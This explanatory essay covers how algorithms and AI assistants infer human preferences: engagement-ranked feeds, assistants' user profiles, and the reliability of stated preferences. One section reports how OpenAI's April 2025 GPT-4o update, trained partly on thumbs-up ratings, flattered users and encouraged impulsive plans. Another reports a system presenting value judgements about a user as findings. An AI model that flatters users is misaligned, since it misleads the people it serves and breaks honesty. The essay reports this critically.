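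None of the standard models can guarantee the right answer if the program is wrong about how the world responds to a person's actions (it may not know that the boiler is broken, for example) or about how much the person discounts the future. Suppose, with invented numbers, that getting up to turn on the heating requires 1 unit of effort from a man, and the flat then takes an hour to warm up. The warmth is worth 1.8 units to him, but he values anything an hour away at half as much, so it feels like 0.9 and he stays on the sofa. A program that assumes he values it at 90% as much will infer that warmth is worth at most about 1.1 units to him. If it could warm the flat before he got home at a cost of 1.5 units, it would wrongly decide not to.

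This result covers only when the program is guaranteed to find exactly the right plans. Skalse and Abate say that a nearly right discount rate will presumably lead to nearly right plans, but they did not analyse that case.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a tiny error in a model of human behaviour can lead to a huge error in the values inferred from it. However, their proof required an invented person whose behaviour differed from the model at precisely the actions the program observed, and real people are unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

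They then proved that under a certain condition the damage is limited:

expected squared error in the values ≤ (2 / c) × error in the human model

Here c reflects how sharply the person's behaviour depends on their values. If c stays the same, halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the inferred values. The condition is, roughly, that if an action becomes less attractive to someone as they value a thing more, valuing it still more never makes the action attractive again. For example, if a man starts turning the heating on as he comes to value warmth more, valuing it still more should not make him turn it off. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem in which this natural-sounding condition fails.

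They also tested the idea with ten real people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so a program that modelled them as experts could infer the wrong target. The program's estimate of the pad's location steadily improved as the researchers made its model more like the real players. This is encouraging, but the program had to infer only one number. The researchers also assumed that the data were enough to identify a single correct answer, so their results do not get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

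The formula also puts no limit on the error when the behaviour is a reflex. A shiver doesn't depend on the woman's values at all, so c is zero. If the program wrongly treats the shiver as a choice, recording it more accurately won't help.

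## What happens when feeds are tuned to what people click?

People often tap on videos and scroll without much thought, though neither action is a reflex like shivering. Social media feeds learn mostly from this kind of implicit feedback, which is behaviour, such as watching a video to the end, that a system treats as a judgement the user never expressed.

### How a feed ranks posts

A typical feed chooses what to show in four steps:

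1. It collects posts that it could show, including recent ones from accounts the person follows.
2. For each post, it predicts how likely the person is to like it, reply to it, share it or spend time on it.
3. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, and adds up the results.
4. It puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

If P is the probability of an action and w is its weight, the total is:

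score = w(like) × P(like) + w(reply) × P(reply) + … and so on for every action the feed predicts.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement in April 2023, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's algorithm reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like or comment on it.

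The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) report in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* that a predicted reply could count for up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. That figure comes from code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, and the company may have changed the weights since.

Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a woman has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply 27, the photo scores 0.10 + 27 × 0.001, or about 0.13. An insulting political post that she has a 2% chance of liking and a 1% chance of replying to scores 0.02 + 27 × 0.01, or 0.29. The feed therefore ranks the political post above the photo, although she is five times as likely to like the photo. If she replies to tell the author he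 is wrong, her reply may lead the feed to show her more posts like his.

### One user with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host. A guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips, so the host refills the bowl. The guest may be delighted, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. If the guest had eaten salad instead, the host could be more confident that the guest wanted more.

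In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one before the reflective self can consider leaving. The reflective self looks ahead, and decides whether to open the app at all. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, until it has had enough. Further items are worth nothing to it.
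- W is the value of what the user could be doing instead.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

If the user opens the app, the averages for a session are:

items viewed = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p)

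In each formula, the part before the plus or minus sign covers the items the reflective self wants. The part after it covers the items the user views after her reflective self has had enough, each of which lowers her utility by W.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman watches short videos in the evening. Each video is worth 1.5 to her until she has had enough, and the time it takes would be worth 1 spent on something else. After each video there is a 90% chance that she still wants more, so she wants ten videos on average.

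| Chance that a video pulls her on to the next | Videos watched | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 5 |
| 50% | 11 | 4 |
| 75% | 13 | 2 |
| 80% | 14 | 1 |
| 85% | 0 | 0 |

As the videos become harder to stop watching, she watches more of them and benefits less. At 85%, opening the app would leave her worse off on average, so she stops using it. A company that saw only how much she watched would think its changes were working better and better until she suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues think this may be why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

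The company could also have got her to watch 14 videos by making them better. If the chance that she still wanted more rose from 90% to about 93%, and nothing pulled her on against her wishes, her sessions would be just as long on average, but her net benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

This problem arises even when the platform is trying to make its users happy, as it is in the model, because it assumes that longer use means happier users. That assumption works well when nothing in the feed strongly tempts people to keep going and all of it is about equally valuable. It can fail even for someone with no impulsive self, if the feed offers content that takes longer but is worth less. For example, a man who wants to fix a tap may watch six long videos when one short one would have shown him how.

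The right remedy also depends on the content. Suppose one in ten items in the woman's feed is a reminder to take a break. The reminder has no value or pull of its own and doesn't change how much she wants more videos. The reminders would raise her net benefit from 1 to about 1.3 in the feed with an 80% pull, but cut it from 5 to about 3.9 in the feed with no pull, where they would only get in the way of videos she wanted.

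This analysis treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. That is a value judgement of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann argued no program can avoid, and it is not always right. Someone who laughs at silly videos for an hour and then says she should have read a novel may be expressing guilt rather than her better judgement. We also can't use the model to estimate how often longer use makes people worse off, because its numbers don't come from real users.

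### Working back to a state of mind

In *The Inversion Problem* (2024), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, with Jens Ludwig, also argue that algorithms should infer people's mental states and not just predict their behaviour. The noisy-rational model is poorly suited to inferring mental states from automatic behaviour, because it treats every action as a choice.

Suppose two men each watch a video about sharpening knives to the end. One searched for it because his knives are blunt. The other was half asleep when it autoplayed. A program that only predicts behaviour may learn to show both of them more knife videos. To treat them differently, it needs a model in which searching for a video usually reflects a deliberate wish and watching one that autoplayed often doesn't.

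In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, while the impulsive self often decides whether to stay. How often people return is therefore better evidence that they benefit than how long they stay, and Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms look at how many people use them as well as how long sessions last. Return visits are still imperfect evidence, since plenty of people also open apps out of habit.

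### Twitter's choices and its users' answers

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's engagement ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension. It covered the screen while it collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read both sets in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

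The recent tweets make a useful comparison because people choose whom to follow. If someone follows many angry people, both sets will contain angry tweets, so any extra anger in Twitter's set comes from the ranking. The table expresses each difference in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the answers about the recent tweets varied.

| What participants judged | Twitter's ranking compared with recent tweets |
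|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards a rival political group | +0.24 |
| Their own anger after reading | +0.27 |
| Their own happiness after reading | +0.12 |
| Their opinion of the other political side after reading | −0.17 |
| Whether they wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether they wanted to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

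Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the engagement ranking than with a list of recent tweets, so by that measure they prefer the ranking. But users surveyed by Milli and colleagues barely preferred the tweets it chose overall, and they liked its political tweets less than those in the recent list.

Tweets chosen by engagement ranking did slightly better overall than those in a chronological feed, so these results don't show that the ranking gives people a feed they dislike. But such a small gain is a poor result for a sophisticated system that predicts ten kinds of behaviour for each tweet.

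The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also had to think about every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past, and questions about anger may have made them more critical. The study measured their reactions at one moment, so it can't show whether the ranking had a lasting effect on their political attitudes.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed that ranked tweets by stated preference. They scored each of the roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted to see more like it, 0 if the person was indifferent and −1 if the person did not want more, then selected the ten with the highest scores. These tweets expressed less anger, sadness and anxiety and more happiness than those selected by Twitter's ranking, and were less partisan and less hostile.

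However, the feed became less partisan and hostile almost entirely because it showed fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Readers had asked for a more pleasant feed, and they got one partly by seeing less from people they disagreed with.

The researchers had broken ties at random. When they broke them in favour of less hostile tweets, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more tweets from their own side. This improvement came from a goal that the researchers added, not from following users' wishes more closely. The simulation also had few chances to find polite tweets from the other side, because it had only 20 tweets to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, whereas a platform could search through far more.

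### Likes, replies and arguments

Some kinds of engagement may be much better evidence than others of what people want. Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in the autumn of 2024 and asked how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition and caring for others. They used a language model to identify these values in posts. They compared each person's values with those in posts from accounts the person followed, and with the values that X's ranking tended to promote.

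People's values had a correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but −0.15 with the values that the ranking promoted. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings of values were identical, and −1 that they were exactly reversed. The correlation with promoted values was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. A repeat of the study again found a negative correlation for Democrats, but a very slightly positive one for Republicans.

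Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the reason. The posts that people liked and reposted tended to match their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. People often reply to argue, so a ranking that weights replies heavily can end up showing them more of the posts they argue with.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Replies made up only 6.8% of people's engagement, so the 961 likes, reposts and replies the researchers analysed would include about 65 replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs a test of cause and effect. If it is right, a company could improve its feed considerably by changing one weight, without asking its users anything.

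### Ten coins and one minute

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared what young adults engaged with to what they said they wanted. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and interact with them as they normally would. They then saw eight new posts of the same kinds and divided ten coins among them according to how much they wanted similar posts in their ideal feed.

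The final group was 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. They gave significantly more coins to posts from high-quality sources than to posts from low-quality ones, but did not engage with the high-quality sources significantly more. One participant described liking a post about a conspiracy theory and then getting many similar posts they didn't want.

We can't estimate from this study how common such gaps are, because the researchers wanted to interview people who had one and left out four people who didn't. The criterion was also easy to meet, since people had a gap if they engaged with a low-quality post but gave that kind of post no more than one coin. With ten coins for eight posts, a person who spread the coins as evenly as possible would give most posts just one. Somebody with no strong views about news could therefore have counted as having a gap after a single careless like.

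In the interviews, participants built a news feed for an imaginary person from 15 posts. They tended to put more trustworthy sources at the top than a ranking by total engagement did. Their feeds were about as politically mixed as that ranking, whereas the stated preferences in the Twitter study favoured the reader's own side. This difference may arise because people choose more balanced news for someone else than for themselves.

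Four of the 20 built something close to an engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a social media company. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which sources were reliable, so a system that followed their choices exactly would not have given them the feed they had asked for.

### What a list of interests leaves out

Asking people what they want has its own problems, and economists have usually trusted behaviour more. Milli and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in the published version of their study that what people say may not predict what they do, and may depend on what they think a researcher wants to hear. A list of interests is also short and soon out of date. People can't choose in advance to follow an earthquake that happens next month, and a woman who chose "sport" when she installed a news app may since have had a baby and stopped following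 football.

Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, provides some evidence on how much such lists miss. Park examined six months of records from a mobile news app whose users had selected the categories that interested them. For 77% of 698 users, the category they clicked on most was among their stated interests. Because many people choose the same popular categories, the figure was still between 55% and 62% when Park matched users with lists at random, in two ways.

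The lists did worse at capturing the range of what people read. Park compared each person's stated categories with the three they clicked on most, and divided the number of categories that appeared in both groups by the number that appeared in at least one. Someone who selects politics, sport and science but mostly reads about politics, crime and celebrities scores 1/5, or 0.2. The average score was 0.23, compared with 0.14 to 0.16 by chance.

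This supports the argument that behaviour reveals interests missing from a profile, though the low score exaggerates the gap. Because Park counted only the top three clicked categories, someone who listed ten interests could not score above 0.3, even if all three were on the list. Many users had also clicked on very few articles, and among those with at least ten clicks, the average rose to 0.31.

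Clicks also gave a narrow picture of readers' interests, with 69% going to the most popular category. The most recommended category made up only 37% of recommendations. About 65% of clicks came through the app's headline sections, so some may reflect a story's prominence more than the reader's tastes. A click also records only that someone opened an article, which they may have closed after one sentence.

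Park could not test whether behaviour keeps up with changing interests better than profiles do, because the records contained only one version of each person's profile. It probably does, at least for interests that people act on. A man who has just received a worrying diagnosis may click on every article about the disease, and a feed could detect this interest within hours, long before he thought of updating his profile. His clicks would not reveal whether he was glad to find the articles or wished the app would stop showing them.

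## How do AI assistants infer needs that users have not stated?

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT has an advantage over a feed because its users tell it what they want in words, but they leave a lot out. A man who types "write to my landlady about the broken boiler" may not mention that he wants to stay on good terms with her. The assistant has to guess this from the wording of his request, past conversations, or a record of what he does on his computer. The assistant's developer may also train it on users' ratings and follow-up messages such as "no, friendlier".

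Developers often say that AI assistants infer "unstated needs", but most of these are preferences the user hasn't put into words, such as a wish to keep his landlady happy. If the assistant guesses a preference wrongly, the user can correct it. A need in the stricter sense can exist even if the user denies it, so an assistant that acts on needs may overrule him.

### A drink with a sandwich

*Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) gives the example of someone who says "Get me something to drink with my sandwich". Iced green tea, water and coffee would all be correct responses, but the person may like only one of them. A language model that knows nothing else about the person can rule out soup, but its choice among the drinks is largely arbitrary.

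The CLIPR system briefly interviews the user, then writes a list of rules in plain English, which a language model reads before each later decision. On three sets of ambiguous requests, the rules raised the share of decisions that matched the user's preferences from 50% to 83%, from 28% to 48%, and from 31% to 67%, compared with a model that had no information about the user. Giving the model examples with the right answers worked just as well on the first set, but scored only 27% on the third. In a separate study with 30 people, CLIPR also did better than the alternatives, and participants found it less effort than a method that continually asked for feedback.

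Even a direct answer can turn into a bad rule. In an excerpt from the user study, the system asks whether the user prefers cold or hot drinks with a meal. The user answers "Cold, always", and the system writes "Always serve drinks cold", which would also apply to cocoa at bedtime. The user then asks to avoid caffeine after 2 pm. The system writes this as "after lunch", which would stop someone who eats at noon from having a coffee at one. Unless the user said more elsewhere in the interview, both rules go further than the answers.

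If CLIPR's accuracy falls unusually far below its past average, it can ask the user another question and rewrite its rules. It keeps the new rules only if they do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions it has made since the last rewrite, which prevents one careless answer from replacing rules that were working.

The same check could cause errors when people's preferences change. Hyk and Saisubramanian assume that preferences stay the same while the system is in use. Suppose a woman on a diet asks for fruit 40 times, then gives up the diet and asks for cake five times. The rule "she wants cake" fits her last five requests but not the previous 40, so the system would reject it and keep bringing her fruit.

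### When a memory doesn't belong

Interviewing every user takes time, so other systems build a profile from what the user has already said and done. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *POPI*, split this into two steps. One model reads the user's history and writes a short summary of their preferences. A second model reads the summary along with each new request and writes the answer:

summary = f(history)

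answer = g(request, summary)

Chen and colleagues trained the first model on pairs of answers, each labelled to show which one the user preferred. A summary earns a high score if it makes the second model favour the preferred answer more strongly over the rejected one. Across four benchmarks, the method generally produced answers that suited users better, while cutting the background text the second model had to read by a factor of up to about ten.

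This training rewards useful summaries, which may not be true. If a man prefers technical answers, "is an engineer" and "hates being patronised" might predict his choices equally well, so the score would not show which is right. Their predictions would differ later, when he asks about something other than engineering.

Chen and colleagues also assume that a person's preferences are fairly stable and don't depend on what they ask next. This saves a lot of computing, because the system can write one summary and reuse it. But the assumption fails when a remembered preference doesn't suit the new request. Suppose a programmer always picks the shortest answer to her coding questions. The summary "prefers brief answers" works well for those questions, but it would be a poor guide if she asked how to tell her children that their grandmother has died.

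One remedy is to store the circumstances along with the preference. "Prefers brief answers to coding questions" would have done no harm here. But a narrow memory is less useful, since the programmer may well want short answers about train times too. A person or a model has to decide how far each preference extends, and a few past conversations may not be enough to tell.

### From screenshots to motives

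Kleinberg and colleagues argued that algorithms should infer people's mental states instead of just predicting what they will do. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to build an assistant that does this in *Behavior Latticing*. They describe a student who gets ChatGPT to do her homework. A system that learns only from her behaviour would offer to do the next assignment. But she may want to learn the subject and be too busy with other commitments, in which case the assistant would help her more by keeping some time free for her to study.

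Their method has three steps:

1. Software takes screenshots while the person uses a computer, and a model turns them into factual observations, such as that she rejected a rewrite of her paper as "too pretentious".
2. A language model groups each day's observations, looking for ones that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive that would explain each group.
3. The model groups the daily motives in the same way, to find those that last longer than a day.

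The same observation can belong to several groups, each suggesting a different motive. Suppose someone spends the morning on small administrative tasks. If she has also been volunteering for extra work, she may be taking on too much, and an assistant could help her say no to people. If she has urgent jobs she hasn't started, she may be putting them off, and the assistant could help her begin. The final list of motives also records where each one applies, for instance "Presenting academic work", which is one way to avoid using a memory in the wrong context.

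In two studies by Zhao and colleagues, people let the software record their screens for at least four days. In the first, nine people rated statements about themselves, half from the new method and half from an earlier system that mostly records facts, such as which timer app someone uses. In the second, 12 other people rated 140 proposed actions for tasks they were working on. Half came from Dawn, an assistant that used the inferred motives, and half from an assistant that had information only about the task.

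| What people rated | Scale | Comparison system | Using inferred motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| The statement about me is accurate | −3 to 3 | 1.72 | 1.30 |
| It reveals who I am, not just what I do | −3 to 3 | −0.37 | 1.17 |
| The action addresses my underlying needs | 1 to 7 | 3.84 | 4.60 |
| The action is useful right now | 1 to 7 | 4.87 | 4.87 |

People clearly found the inferred motives deeper than the facts, but rated them somewhat less accurate. The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), and Zhao and colleagues conclude that the extra depth didn't reduce accuracy. That seems too strong for a study of nine people, whose ratings are also compatible with a real loss of accuracy.

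Another weakness of the ratings is that people tend to accept vague descriptions of their personality as accurate, which helps to explain the appeal of horoscopes. One participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach the same conclusion about them. This may reflect real insight, but "relies on meticulous tracking systems" and "is motivated by observing peers' progress" would fit a lot of people at a university. A good check would be to show participants motives inferred for somebody else and see whether they rated their own as more accurate.

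The ratings of proposed actions are more informative, because both assistants proposed ways to help with the same task. When one participant was preparing a research presentation, the ordinary assistant offered to draft an outline. Dawn had inferred that she used AI partly as a substitute for a mentor, and offered to list questions her PhD committee might ask. Participants thought Dawn's proposals served their underlying needs better, but found both assistants' proposals equally useful in the short term.

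But participants were mostly judging proposals, so the study can't show whether the presentation went better. The assistants attempted a sample of the actions and completed 72% of them, and participants rated the quality of the work slightly below the middle of the scale.

### Is cooking a distraction?

Some of the errors came from having too little data. One woman said that several conclusions about her were skewed because the software had recorded her only during spring break, a problem that more weeks of recording would help with. Longer recording would not help with another error, in which the system told a man that cooking with friends was in tension with his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but questioned the system's conclusion that this was bad for him, wondering, "Is my life in disarray because I cook too much?"

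Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies here. The screenshots may show that he cooks when he could be working, but whether he is neglecting his research or enjoying his life depends on a judgement about values. The system made that judgement and presented it as a finding about him. The judgement might be most persuasive to someone who already feels guilty about taking an evening off.

Another participant described some of the conclusions as "dramatized". Any system that must find a motive behind everything is likely to have this fault, because a lot of behaviour has no interesting motive. Someone who checks Instagram during a difficult task may be anxious about the task, or her phone may have buzzed. Zhao and colleagues suggest letting the model express uncertainty or decline to interpret, though they say how to do this is still an open problem. They also suggest combining observation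 with conversation, since observation alone will always miss some of the context.

### Inferring a goal in time to help

An assistant in a kitchen has to work out what someone is doing quickly enough to help. In *MindZero*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to infer a person's goal from the first few actions, so that a helper could join in. For example, a woman who takes out a plate may be laying the table for one, but if she takes out another, she may also need a second fork.

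The researchers did not have to tell the model what anyone wanted. Given part of a task, it proposed several goals and a probability for each. It earned a score based on how well they explained the person's actions:

score = Σ q(g) × log[P(actions | g) × P(g)] − Σ q(g) × log q(g)

Here g is a possible goal, q(g) is the probability the model assigns to it, and P(g) is how plausible the goal was beforehand. The first sum rewards the model for favouring plausible goals that would make the observed actions likely. The second rewards it for spreading probability over several goals.

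Suppose, for example, that P(actions | g) × P(g) is 0.3 for the goal "a table for one" and 0.1 for "a table for two". The first goal is three times as likely, so by Bayes' rule it should get a probability of 75%.

| Probability given to "a table for one" | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | −1.06 |
| 75% | −0.92 |
| 100% | −1.20 |

The model scores best by being 75% sure. Without the second sum, it would score best by being certain, and the helper might put away the second plate.

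In a simulated household, a helper using the small trained model let the main character finish tasks 19.1% faster. The same model before training gave a 2.3% speed-up, and two much larger models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, gave 9.4% and 17.7%. In a simpler grid world, the two larger models did not help, because their guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning round and never picked anything up.

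The model sped people up more when it kept several possible goals open. The speed-up fell from 19.1% to 10.3% when Zhang and colleagues made the model propose only one goal at a time, and to 5.2% when they removed the reward for spreading its probability across goals.

P(g) also keeps a model from settling on a goal so broad that almost any action fits it, such as the woman wanting to move every object in the house. In the household tests, another language model scored how sensible each goal was, giving low scores to goals like putting an apple in the dishwasher. These scores are a normative assumption of the sort that Armstrong and Mindermann said no program could do without. Leaving them out cut the speed-up only slightly, to 17.0%, perhaps because the simulated people had only a few types of goal.

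Zhang and colleagues then tested the helper with 12 real people, who each did four of the household tasks in the simulation. The trained model made them 19.7% faster on average, compared with 2.6% for the untrained one. Gemini-3-Flash made them 23.4% faster, but its difference from the trained model was not statistically significant. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

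These results show that the model can infer a goal early enough to be useful. But the researchers chose the tasks, so each one had a right answer, and they measured success by speed. At home, people may not know exactly what they are going to cook, and a man making dinner with his daughter may not want to finish faster. Researchers would also need to ask people whether they welcome the help.

*AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a slower method that builds a new model of the person's mind for each question. It starts with a few elements, such as the person's goal, and adds others, such as a belief, if they make the conclusion certain enough to justify the extra computing. This keeps the model simple, but a more certain conclusion isn't always more accurate. In the earlier example of the man who left his heating off, the program that ignored his fuel bill gave the more certain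 answer, so this rule would favour it.

### How thumbs-up ratings helped to produce flattery

The methods so far try to learn about one person, but a company can use ratings to change how its model treats everybody. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI started to withdraw it on 28 April.

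OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write several answers, scoring the answers, and making the high-scoring ones more likely. The score combines several signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. In the April update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

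An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. A man asks what to think of his plan to leave his job and sell candles. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 4 on the predicted thumbs rating, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on main signal / thumbs rating | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% / 20% | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| 60% / 40% | 6.4 | 7.2 |

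Changing the weights is enough to make the flattering answer score highest, and training then makes such answers more common, even if nobody decided that flattery is good.

A thumbs-up is a stated preference, since the user presses the button to express an opinion. But users usually press it soon after reading the answer. That is late enough to judge a joke, but a user who asks for advice on selling candles won't know whether it was any good until he has tried to sell some. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

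The company's tests failed to stop the release partly because they relied on similar evidence. Before launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small group of users and looked at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers, and how they used the product. If people rate flattery highly in training, they will probably rate it highly in the test too. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery at that stage. It released the update based on the users' ratings, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

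We don't know how much of the problem came from the thumbs signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The company said memory had made flattery worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. To separate these causes, it would have to train versions that differed in only one of them and compare the results.

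OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a model's launch. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The problem extends well beyond one model. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 *Science* paper by Myra Cheng and others whose title says that flattering AI "decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence".

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* contain smaller examples of the same difficulty. In January 2026, the company reduced one model's thinking time at two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. They probably did, but a delay is easier to notice than a slightly worse answer. In March, OpenAI reduced the use of teasers like "You'll never believe…" at the end of another model's answers. It didn't say where the habit came from. Training on users' reactions could produce it, since a teaser gets people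 to reply, but this is a guess.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI already had a written policy against flattery when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o in April. The policy was in the Model Spec, a public document in which the company describes how it wants its models to behave. The release is therefore a good reason to treat the Model Spec as a statement of aims, and to look elsewhere for evidence of what the models do.

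OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times, most recently in August 2026. Its published policies on unstated wants and needs include these:

| Issue | What OpenAI wants its models to do | Source of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Unstated goals | Try to understand the user's goals and clarify uncertain details, without pushing an agenda | Announcement of an earlier version |
| Reading too much into a request | Act only within limits that the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, and prefer actions that can be undone | September 2025 update |
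| Wellbeing | Acknowledge distress without reinforcing delusions, and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant | October 2025 update |
| Autonomy | Give users as much freedom as is safe and feasible | October 2025 version |

The limit on actions also depends on inference, because it allows implicit agreement. Suppose a woman asks an assistant to "sort out" her inbox. She has surely agreed to let it move some messages, but she may not have agreed to let it delete the old ones. The preference for actions that can be undone helps here, because if the assistant archives the old messages and she wanted them deleted, she has lost very little.

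Wellbeing and autonomy are harder to reconcile. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "a tool designed to empower users and developers". In March 2026, OpenAI explained that it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But users can't switch off the rule about isolation and emotional reliance. If a lonely man says he would rather talk to ChatGPT than to his neighbours, OpenAI has already decided that the assistant should not simply go along with that preference.

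That may well be the right decision. The man likes the conversations, but that is poor evidence that they are good for him, for much the same reason that a thumbs-up is poor evidence of good advice. Still, the company is judging what a very large number of people need, and the man might also be right about his neighbours.

To follow the policy on distress, the model must recognise distress in what people type. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-5 Instant to do this better, with guidance from mental health experts, and that the model now did this as well as a slower one. The announcement gave no figures for how often the model missed distress or saw it where there was none. Because most conversations don't involve distress, even a good detector could produce mostly false alarms. Many of these might come from figures of speech such as "this spreadsheet is killing me".

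## How reliable is what people say they want?

Asking people what they want is the obvious way to check a guess about it, but their answers are only further evidence. Suppose a heating program has inferred that a man likes the cold, and it asks him on its screen whether he does. A "no" could correct the guess, but his answer could also be misleading. He may misjudge how he would feel in a warmer flat, want to sound thrifty, be mistaken about his own reasons, or understand the question differently from how the designer meant it.

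### Imagined choices and flattering answers

Many questions about preferences are hypothetical. If a survey asks a man in July how warm he would like his flat in January, he has to imagine being cold. He can also say he would pay £20 a month for two more degrees without having to pay it. Economists test such answers by offering people the same purchase for real money, and call the difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay "hypothetical bias".

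What people say they would buy can shift with what they have just read. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people in the United States to imagine buying four products for a friend, including a camera and a dog leash, and to rate on a five-point scale how likely they were to buy each one. When participants read an AI-written summary of customer reviews, their ratings moved towards the summary's verdict by about 0.6 of a point on average. Nobody bought anything, and the researchers acknowledge that buying for a friend removes the personal stake of a real purchase. Finding out whether people are harder to sway when they spend their own money would require a study with real purchases.

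The wish to look good is harder to correct for, because people may not know that it is affecting their answers. *A Model of Justification* (2020) describes an experiment in which people compared a male and a female candidate, one with more education and the other with more experience. They tended to prefer the man whether he had more education or more experience, but they denied that gender had played a role and cited whichever advantage he had. Someone who heard only one of these explanations would probably have believed it.

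In another experiment in the same paper, people acted as investment advisers and could earn a bribe for recommending a particular asset. They apparently felt able to take the bribe only if they could convince themselves that the asset was better. This suggests that people also want to look good to themselves, so making a survey anonymous may not be enough to get accurate answers. For example, a man who disapproves of waste may sincerely report that he sleeps better in a cold bedroom even if he doesn't.

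### Reasons for choices people didn't make

People can also give convincing reasons for a choice they never made. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for an explanation, but in three of the 15 trials used a card trick to hand over the other one. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, and some explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this "choice blindness". *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* lists later demonstrations with consumer preferences, moral decisions and reports of symptoms.

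In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the trick with the kind of task that companies use to train AI assistants. Fifty people compared pairs of AI answers and picked the better one. Four times per person, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked and asked for their reasons. Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When shown the other answer, which says that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

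Wu concludes that people construct preferences while answering, so their choices are unreliable training data. The experiment is better evidence that their reasons are unreliable than that their choices are. In ordinary training, a company records the first choice, and nobody swaps it afterwards. To show that the choices are unstable, Wu would have needed to give people the same pairs again. Many of the choices may have been close calls, since participants agreed with the existing verdicts on these pairs only 56% of the time.

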